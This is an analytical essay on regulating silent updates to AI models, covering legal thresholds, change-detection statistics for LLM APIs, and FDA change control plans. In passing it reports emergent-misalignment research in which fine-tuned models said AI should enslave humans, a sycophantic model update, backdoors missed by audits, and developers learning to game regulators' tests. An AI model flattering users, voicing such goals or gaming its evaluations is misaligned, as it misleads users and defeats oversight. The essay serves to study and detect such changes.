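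The purpose of these laws suggests a narrow reading of "substantially". In New York, the frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. So an update that made a chatbot flatter its users could fall outside a company's test even if most users noticed. It is also unclear whether a new system prompt counts as modifying the "model", since the Act defines a model's weights but does not mention prompts.

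Even when a company owes a report, the Act does not require the company to describe the change. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. A customer who wanted to know what had changed would have to compare the old and new reports, which might differ only in their release dates.

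New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's Department of Technology must review that state's definitions every year and may recommend changes. Adding a definition of "substantially modified" would be useful.

Companies and their critics have already disagreed about which releases should have a safety report. In April 2025, before either American law existed, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without its usual system card. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. That argument is harder to make under the American laws, which define "frontier" by a count of computing operations. Companies have more room under these laws to argue that their latest release was not a substantial modification.

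### The triggers that developers wrote for themselves

The large developers had published safety frameworks before these laws required them. Their tests for an updated model mixed computing power with capability.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. The policy defined this as either an increase of at least four times in "effective compute", a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The second condition would cover a series of small updates, since the company had to add them together.

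Under its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Its revised framework of April 2025 replaced that threshold with a description of what it covered: new frontier models, significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, and incremental updates that turned out to be unexpectedly and significantly more capable.

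The table compares the wording of these tests with the public rules.

| Rule | Test for an update | How it defines the test |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for firms that modify another company's model | "Significant change" | An indicative threshold of one-third of the original training compute |
| EU Code of Practice | Justification "materially undermined" | Examples, without a level |
| California and New York | "Substantially modified" | No definition in the law; large developers explain their own test |
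| Anthropic, May 2025 | "Notably more capable" | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A significant change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Examples, without a level |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Growth in effective compute or progress in fine-tuning | Sixfold, or three months |

Numerical thresholds gave the companies less room for argument, but only about the quantity being measured. An update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 would have been very unlikely to increase effective compute fourfold. The rules about months of fine-tuning might have led to a test, but it would have been for dangerous capabilities rather than flattery, so a model that flattered users could still have passed.

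### Small training runs with large effects

Computing power is useful as a threshold partly because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, since it has to reserve the hardware. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. They report the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how they calculated it.

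A threshold based on computing power is harder to dispute than one based on words like "substantial" or "significant". Two engineers with the same records should reach similar totals for the computing power used, whereas members of the Federal Labor Relations Authority disagreed about the effect of a memo about Skype. The Commission prefers a single number because it combines model size with the amount of training data, but it calls computing power an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

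A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to five to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, most of them well behind the most advanced. A threshold set as a share of the original model's training compute, such as Europe's one-third, avoids this problem because it grows with the models.

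The larger weakness is that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

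If each example contained 500 tokens, the whole set would come to 3 million tokens. Reaching the one-third threshold in the earlier example took 4.2 trillion tokens, so the training run would have had to be about 1.4 million times as large for the European rule to apply.

Another comparison in the same study is even stronger evidence against using computing power as a proxy. In another set of examples, the assistant gave the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, although the two training runs were almost the same size. The runs differed in what the examples taught the model about the assistant's intentions, which a count of operations does not measure.

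In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in smaller models, including one with only half a billion parameters. Their training data included bad medical advice. They also produced the effect by training a very small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Nature* published an extended version of the first study in January 2026. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a small training run, using a few hundred harmless examples, could restore a misaligned model's behaviour.

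These experiments do not show how often ordinary updates cause such a change. The researchers deliberately chose harmful examples, and they chose some questions because the answers were likely to reveal a problem. A company that trains a model on customer-service conversations has much less reason to worry. But the experiments show that a regulator cannot assume a small training run will change a model's behaviour only slightly.

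Measuring a change by computing power can also overstate its importance. If a company repeated its original training with nearly the same data and methods, it would use as much computing power as before, but customers might notice little difference. Some important changes, such as Grok's rewritten prompt or the shorter thinking time in ChatGPT, use no training compute. Abraham and Bucknall similarly criticize the Commission's threshold for covering mainly fine-tuning and missing many changes to the system layer.

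The one-third rule makes more sense for the Commission's purpose, which was to decide when a firm should take on a provider's duties. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts should not suddenly be treated as an AI developer. Those duties are burdensome enough to justify a high threshold. Telling customers that a model has changed is far less work, so a rule-maker has no reason to use the same threshold for notice.

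### Capability tests and changes in manner

A capability threshold is based on what the updated model can do. It would have covered DeepSeek's July 2026 update, which greatly improved the model's scores on agent work without changing its architecture or size. If the company tests the whole service, the threshold can also cover changes to the system layer, such as a new search tool or longer thinking time, which may raise the score as much as retraining does.

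Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full re-evaluation when a model's scores on a set of tests shift by more than a fixed amount, when its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or when it gains a dangerous capability. They offer their numbers only as illustrations. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, similarly recommends that, for the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, regulators describe in words which changes matter and add measurable thresholds where feasible. CERRE also includes revised prompts and filters among the changes that can alter a system's risk.

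A capability test gives its result later than a count of operations does, when the company may already have set a release date. Companies can also learn to satisfy whichever tests a regulator chooses. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders questions that the company has not seen. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it.

Capability tests also miss changes in how a model responds to users. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each answer 850 of 1,000 factual questions correctly. The company then tells each version a wrong answer to 1,000 other questions and asks whether it agrees. The old version agrees 100 times and the new one 450 times. A rule requiring notice after a change of five percentage points on the first test would not apply, even though the new version is much more likely to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's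 standard tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o's update for much the same reason.

A rule aimed at dangerous capabilities can also treat a loss of capability as evidence of safety. Under the EU Code, a lower capability score helps a new version qualify as "similarly safe or safer". This is sensible for the risk that someone will use the model to make a weapon, but it would not protect a business whose assistant had become worse at reading invoices.

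Under the Code, changes in a model's "propensities", or tendencies, can reopen an assessment, as can changes in its capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's text lists propensities including misalignment with human intent, a tendency to "hallucinate", discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. Flattery is not listed, but a company could reasonably include it because the list is not exhaustive and the Code elsewhere mentions risks to public mental health. Another company could argue that flattery does not undermine its case that the model is safe from misuse in cyberattacks or weapons work.

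The condition about "known" differences could also miss changes that a company has not measured. If a company has never tested how often its model agrees with false statements, it will not know that the rate has risen from 10 to 45 per cent, and the new version could count as similarly safe. To prevent this, a rule would have to name the tendencies, as well as the capabilities, that a company must test on every update. Agreement with false statements would be easy to add, since the test in the example needs only a list of questions and a wrong answer to each.

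## Measuring a change in behaviour from outside the company

A company's own tests offer no protection if the company skips them or withholds the results. But anyone with access to a hosted model, including customers and regulators, can send it the same requests today and next month and compare the replies. Outside testers cannot see the weights, the system prompt or the router, and an unchanged model's answers also vary, so their tests have to distinguish a change in the service from ordinary variation.

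### Same model or changed model

Statisticians treat detecting a change in behaviour as a hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming that the model has not changed, collects replies on two dates and calculates a number that grows with the difference between them. If the number exceeds a cut-off, the tester rejects the assumption and reports a change. For example, a model that answers "yes" to a question half the time will usually say "yes" between 40 and 60 times in 100 tries. A count of 57 next month would therefore be little evidence of a change, but a count of 80 would be strong evidence.

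As with a notice threshold, a higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Sending more requests can reduce both, but each request costs money. A test that costs hundreds of dollars a year per model is hard to run on hundreds of models.

### The probabilities behind one token

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities on request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these numbers to build a very cheap test:

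1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Services return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. The tester repeats the request, for example ten times, because the values fluctuate slightly with the load on the server and the chip that handles the request. If a token is missing from one reply, the tester fills the gap with the lowest value in that reply.
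3. The tester does the same on a later date and averages each token's log-probability within each set of replies.
4. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 on the first date and −0.7, −1.2 and −3.1 on the second, the differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and S is 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is large, the tester mixes all 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S, repeating this process many times. If only one random split in 100 gives 0.2 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

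Chauvin and colleagues measured accuracy by altering each of five open models in 58 ways, from training it on a single extra example to deleting some of its weights. The accuracy score in the table is the probability that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume running the prompts once an hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

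| Method | Prompts in one pass | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice test | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing, which compares the wording of replies | 25 prompts with 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The new method is clearly cheaper than the algebra questions, but its lead in accuracy is uncertain because the margins of error for the first two methods overlap. All three methods struggled to detect fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used this kind of training to make models broadly misaligned, so a change that is hard for these methods to detect can still be serious.

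The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
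| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights. The host decides how to run such a model, so its behaviour can change even if the published weights do not. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 37 therefore remain suspected changes with no confirmed cause.

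The count of zero for OpenAI is good news for developers who use its API, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT, which the researchers did not monitor. Providers can also make this kind of monitoring harder. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there and makes longer tests cost more.

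### Services that reveal no probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect a change in a model using only the text of its replies. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero, so that the model should always choose the likeliest one. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations on the server decide which one appears. Even a very small change to the model's weights tends to break the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

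The tester finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This worked on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints the researchers tested. The tester then sends each of five border inputs 50 times to record how often each token appears, and later checks them with three requests each. On altered copies of open models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

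If a check sends only three requests and two tokens are still perfectly tied, all three replies will show the same token a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses will all match. A single check of a single prompt would therefore often suggest a change that had not happened. The researchers dealt with this by averaging over the prompts and, on live services, counting only shifts that lasted at least four days. That rule would have excluded a fault as short as the worst hour of Claude's misrouted requests in August 2025.

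Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many parameters. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this kind of replacement "product drift" and uses "version drift" for changes in how a provider delivers the same model.

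### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is reliable for a single comparison, but a tester who runs it every hour, or 8,760 times a year, should expect about 88 false alarms a year for each endpoint. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first week is 82 per cent. If each endpoint really changes 0.86 times a year, an estimate based on the 37 suspected changes, and the test catches each change once, only about one alarm in 100 is real.

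One remedy is a much higher cut-off. For their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint, instead of using the random-split test. This strict rule should produce very few false alarms, but it probably missed some smaller changes, so the count of 37 may be too low.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that a regulator can repeat while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit. The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, on each batch of outputs, that the old and new models score differently on some behaviour, such as toxic language. The tester reports a change if the gambler reaches $20. If the models are the same, no betting strategy makes money on average,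 and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 per cent, however long the betting continues. When the researchers removed the safety training from three models, the test detected even the least altered copies of one of them almost 80 per cent of the time.

When a tester compares many groups of users or questions at once, some will look worse by chance. Eyuboglu and colleagues allowed for this by dividing their 5 per cent error rate by the number of groups. With 100 groups, the error rate for each would be 0.05 per cent. Testing a long list of protected uses therefore requires large sets of questions.

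### Detectable changes and material ones

These tests can detect changes that no customer would notice. The log-probability method often detected a model that had trained on one extra example. One of its 37 live detections, at Chutes, was probably a superficial change in how the service displayed tokens, since the probabilities had stayed the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that flagged a change at the hosting firm Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier.

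Chauvin and colleagues think providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because even a small one can stop a researcher from reproducing a result. That is a good argument for keeping a dated log that researchers can consult, but it does little to justify sending every user a notice about a broken machine.

A test can also miss a change that matters a great deal. The letter "x" would not have triggered the hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5, which applied only to requests about building frontier AI. Nor would it trigger a filter that blocks questions about painkillers. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular input.

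Their test reports a change only when the difference in behaviour exceeds a tolerance set by the user, and they suggest choosing that tolerance by comparison with a familiar difference. In one experiment they retrained a Llama model separately on five groups of ordinary tasks and measured how toxic its language became. They first set the tolerance at 0.0038, the difference produced by changing the original model's sampling settings, and the test flagged all five retrained models every time. As they raised the tolerance towards 0.076, the difference between the original model and a version trained to refuse less, the test stopped flagging models whose change was smaller than the tolerance. The same model could therefore count as changed or unchanged depending on the tolerance chosen.

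The same choice can be hidden in the design of a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for hosts that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Honest hosts run the same model with different sampling settings, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, so the test's developers tried 16 to 19 such configurations and set the cut-off high enough to allow for them all. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. Two older tests with cut-offs set in the same way detected nothing when a host used the cheaper model for a tenth of its replies. With 200 requests, the new test caught such a host at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

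In another set-up, the host swapped in the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform, and the test never detected the swap, even with 400 requests. A regulator would want to detect that kind of swap. The test also treats a default system prompt as legitimate variation. This is reasonable for catching fraud, but a notice rule based on the test could miss a rewritten prompt like Grok's.

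### A drift score for outcomes

A rule about material change needs a measure closer to what users experience. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple one:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome version t produces for it, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests whose type of outcome differs between one version and the next. When the insurer's assistant stopped estimating payments on incomplete claims, the outcome changed for at least 68 of the 500 stored claims, so D is at least 13.6 per cent.

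D does not show whether the new outcomes are better, and Abbas and colleagues present it as a way to find the requests that need inspection. It also misses any change in what an answer says, so it could have been close to zero for GPT-4o's sycophantic update. Abbas and colleagues suggest scoring correctness alongside D. A regulator could also define the outcomes more finely. If the two outcomes are "agrees with a false statement" and "does not agree", a rise in agreement from 10 to 45 per cent gives a D of at least 35 per cent.

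The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of outcomes. If only one in 1,000 requests in a general test set were an incomplete claim, the insurer's change would move D by less than 0.1 per cent. Detecting a loss of numerical precision also depends on the prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a small model stored at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 was detected in 42 per cent of replies to one prompt and 6 per cent of replies to another, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

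Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on two sets of requests. A permanent set allows versions to be compared over time, and a fresh set shows how the system handles requests that have changed since the permanent one was written.

Like average accuracy, a single total for D can hide a large change, so a company should report D separately for each important use. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model in June and August under an identifier with fixed weights, and found that one component of the model's bias had halved while another had not changed. Even a careful search for groups leaves much unexplained, as the groups that Eyuboglu and colleagues found in three image services accounted for only 5 to 17 per cent of the unevenness in how the updates changed results.

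As with negative flips, the cut-off for D has to allow for the model's normal variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, in the 2023 study of ChatGPT, runs of the same version differed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. A model with 7 per cent variation would exceed a 5 per cent cut-off without any update, so the tester should set the cut-off above the highest result from comparing several runs of the old version with each other. A larger test set also gives a more precise estimate. If the true value of D is 5 per cent, a set of 200 requests will usually give a result between 2 and 8 per cent, and a set of 2,000 between 4 and 6.

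### Ten updates of 2 per cent

D as defined uses a rolling baseline, meaning that it compares each version with the one before it. Suppose a rule requires notice when D exceeds 5 per cent, and a company makes ten updates that each change the outcome of an independently chosen 2 per cent of requests. Leaving random variation aside, D is 2 per cent for every update, so none requires notice. But the ten updates together leave only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, of requests unaffected, so about 18 per cent have had their outcome changed at least once since the last full evaluation.

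Using a fixed baseline means comparing every version with the one that went through that evaluation. Some requests change twice and return to their original outcome, so the measured difference is slightly smaller than the share of requests whose outcome changed at least once. The last column below assumes each request has only two possible outcomes.

| Updates so far | Change from previous version | Touched since the evaluation | Different from the evaluated version |
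|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 2% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18.3% | 16.8% |

With a fixed baseline, the company would have to give notice at the third update. The figures depend on the updates being independent. If all ten affected the same borderline requests, they would affect only 2 per cent in total, and if they never overlapped, they would affect 20 per cent. A company that uses a rolling baseline cannot tell these cases apart, because it never compares the latest version with the one that was evaluated.

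The log-probability monitor compared each day's readings with the previous day's, so it could miss a change that a provider spread over several weeks. The monitor that Leshin and colleagues built instead keeps a fixed baseline and adds up evidence of change from it. In trials, it detected a new model or a lower precision at its next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, but comparing only neighbouring checks might never have revealed such a small change.

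After each detection, however, their monitor adopts the latest version as its new baseline. That suits a customer who wants to know when something changed, but a notice rule that reset its baseline this way could mislead. In the example, the company would give notice at the third, sixth and ninth updates, each time reporting a change of about 6 per cent. By the ninth, the updates would have affected almost 17 per cent of outcomes. The baseline should therefore reset only when the company has fully evaluated the new version. The company could store the old model's outcomes on the permanent test set instead of keeping that model running.

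A rolling comparison is still useful to a customer who adopted the previous version last week and wants to know what the latest update changed. Both comparisons can use the same test results, so a rule could require both with little extra work.

### Matching a served model to its evaluation

To use the evaluated version as a baseline, an outsider must first find out which version was evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard tests whether public information is enough to do this. It covers nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts.

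The scorecard has 29 questions about each of the nine companies, such as whether a customer can pin an exact version, whether the changelog describes changes in behaviour and whether the safety report names the version tested. The maximum score is 37 points. One person scored the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, date and passage for every score. Archived pages showed what the documents had contained up to a year before.

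The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4 per cent of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so its percentage score, 62.9, was slightly higher than OpenAI's, 62.2. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria for hosts, and Fireworks met two.

| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
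|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to fix an exact version | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety results, but nobody outside can connect the results to the service. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not say which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, but some scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest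 score is a cautious way to assess danger, but that score cannot serve as a baseline for the released model.

A single rater scored the companies, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It reports that four companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the code beside that sentence gives three. It also calls Cohere the highest scorer, which is true by percentage but not by points. These errors do not affect the finding that no company offers a way to match its served model to an evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to every zero and found none. A low score shows a lack of public evidence, and a company may keep better records privately.

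### Restrictions on benchmarking

Outside testing can also breach a contract. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere's terms forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict use for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

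The restrictions are less uniform than counting all six together suggests. Only Cohere's terms explicitly mention benchmarking, and a university that checks a model every hour is not obviously building a competing product. An unclear clause can still discourage testing, especially by a small firm that cannot risk losing access to the model. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

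Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. The ban on commercial purposes would exclude many of the businesses with the strongest reason to check a model, so a rule-maker should at least let customers test the services they pay for.

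### Content hashes as proof of version

Statistical tests would be less necessary if a service could prove which version it was running. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. An evaluator can record the hash with the test results, and a customer can later check that the deployment's hash matches. Replicate also keeps older versions available under their hashes, so a tester can rerun the evaluated version alongside the current one. No other company or host on the scorecard offered an equivalent.

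A hash covers only what went into it, so a hash of the weights alone would not reveal a new system prompt. A matching hash shows only that two files are the same, so customers still have to trust that the server used that file. Researchers have developed cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a particular model, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Until proofs become much faster, a regulator could require the company to publish a hash of the whole configuration with each evaluation, and use cheap outside tests to look for signs that the service no longer matches that configuration.

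## Changes described and approved in advance

A company that retrains a model every month would face twelve reviews a year if every measurable change in behaviour required one. Regulators of medical devices and AI systems have therefore allowed companies to describe future changes in advance and explain how they will test them. Once that description has passed an assessment, any change that keeps to it needs no new review.

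### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining the model inside a diagnostic program can easily have such an effect. A law of December 2022 expressly lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

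- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. It also states how often updates will come and whether every device will get the same one.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the criteria that a new version must meet.
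- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

The FDA's current edition (2025) recommends the same three parts. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a particular change. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer can skip a new submission only if the FDA has authorised its plan.

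The FDA wants a plan to contain a small number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind and accepting images from another make of scanner. A plan may not include changes to the device's intended use. The FDA thinks most changes to the conditions or patients the device is meant for would be too hard to assess in advance. Manufacturers record changes too small to need a new submission, but don't include them in the plan.

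Suppose a program that looks for strokes on brain scans must detect at least 90 per cent of strokes and correctly clear at least 85 per cent of healthy patients. A retrained version detects 94 per cent of strokes but clears only 82 per cent of healthy patients, so the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) point out in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that the guidance recommends recording the failed version and not implementing it. The manufacturer can still apply for a new authorisation and argue that detecting more strokes justifies the extra false alarms. If it releases the version without that authorisation, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

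The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, which gave the plan a fixed baseline. The maker also checked that the update was not inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients, which added a rolling baseline.

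American law also uses a fixed baseline when one device serves as the standard for another. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If the older device has since changed under a plan, the new device must match the version the FDA authorised before those changes. The changed version can become the standard only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. This prevents the gradual drift that would be possible if the baseline moved with each change.

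A manufacturer that updates a device under an approved plan does not need a new review, but it still needs to inform users. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer state on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs. The label should also explain how users will learn of updates, for instance through a version history.

Most new AI devices still have no plan. Of the 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 per cent) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025. The share with a plan is probably lower in this larger group, because many of the devices predate the 2022 law. A manufacturer that does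 not expect to retrain its model has no use for a plan, so the figures do not show whether plans work.

Other regulators are taking up the idea. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published principles for such plans (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The forum also limits planned changes to the software's original purpose and expects most revisions of a plan to need new authorisation. It warns that a plan makes the first application more complex for the manufacturer and the regulator. In a separate draft, the FDA proposes similar plans for medical devices in general.

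### How often an approved procedure fails

When the FDA authorises a plan for retraining, it accepts a procedure for making versions that do not exist yet. The same procedure can give different results each time because training involves random choices. Choi and colleagues tested 36 procedures for training a model to recognise false answers, and ran each one 59 times. A regulator that approved every procedure whose average score met the required level would have approved 27, but 15 of those produced a substandard model in more than a tenth of their runs. One procedure usually scored about 97 per cent but failed in about one run in five.

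Testing every new version before release, as a change control plan requires, should catch most of these failures. It works less well if the manufacturer can keep retraining and retesting until a version passes. Suppose a procedure always produces models that are slightly too weak, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. A manufacturer that retrains up to 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. A plan should therefore require a final test on data not used to choose among the attempts. Choi and colleagues recommend such a check, and want the developer to report how many runs failed, including any it discarded.

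They also calculate that a developer needs at least 22 runs without a failure to support a claim that a procedure fails at most one time in ten. A procedure that failed exactly one time in ten would still have about a 10 per cent chance (0.9²²) of succeeding in all 22. Fifty-nine runs of the smallest model in the study took less than seven minutes, but even 22 runs of post-training could be very expensive for a large general-purpose model.

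Good results on one task are weak evidence that a training procedure will work on another. One procedure never failed in 59 runs when the model learned to check answers to questions, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues applied the same settings to dialogue. A regulator should be wary of a plan that relies on tests from one use to justify retraining for another.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

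The EU AI Act uses a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before putting such a system on the market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Under Article 3(23), as CERRE summarises it, a later change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment.

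Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, covered it in the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Suppose a provider assessed and documented a system that adjusts itself to new data as long as its error rate stays below 4 per cent. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent would be covered, but a rise to 6 per cent would not.

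Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, a company doing a new assessment can reuse tests and documents for any aspect that the change does not affect, so the duty is less burdensome than "new system" suggests.

Approval means less under the Act than it does at the FDA. For hiring tools and most other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and decides which future changes to include in it. An authority might not examine those choices until something has gone wrong.

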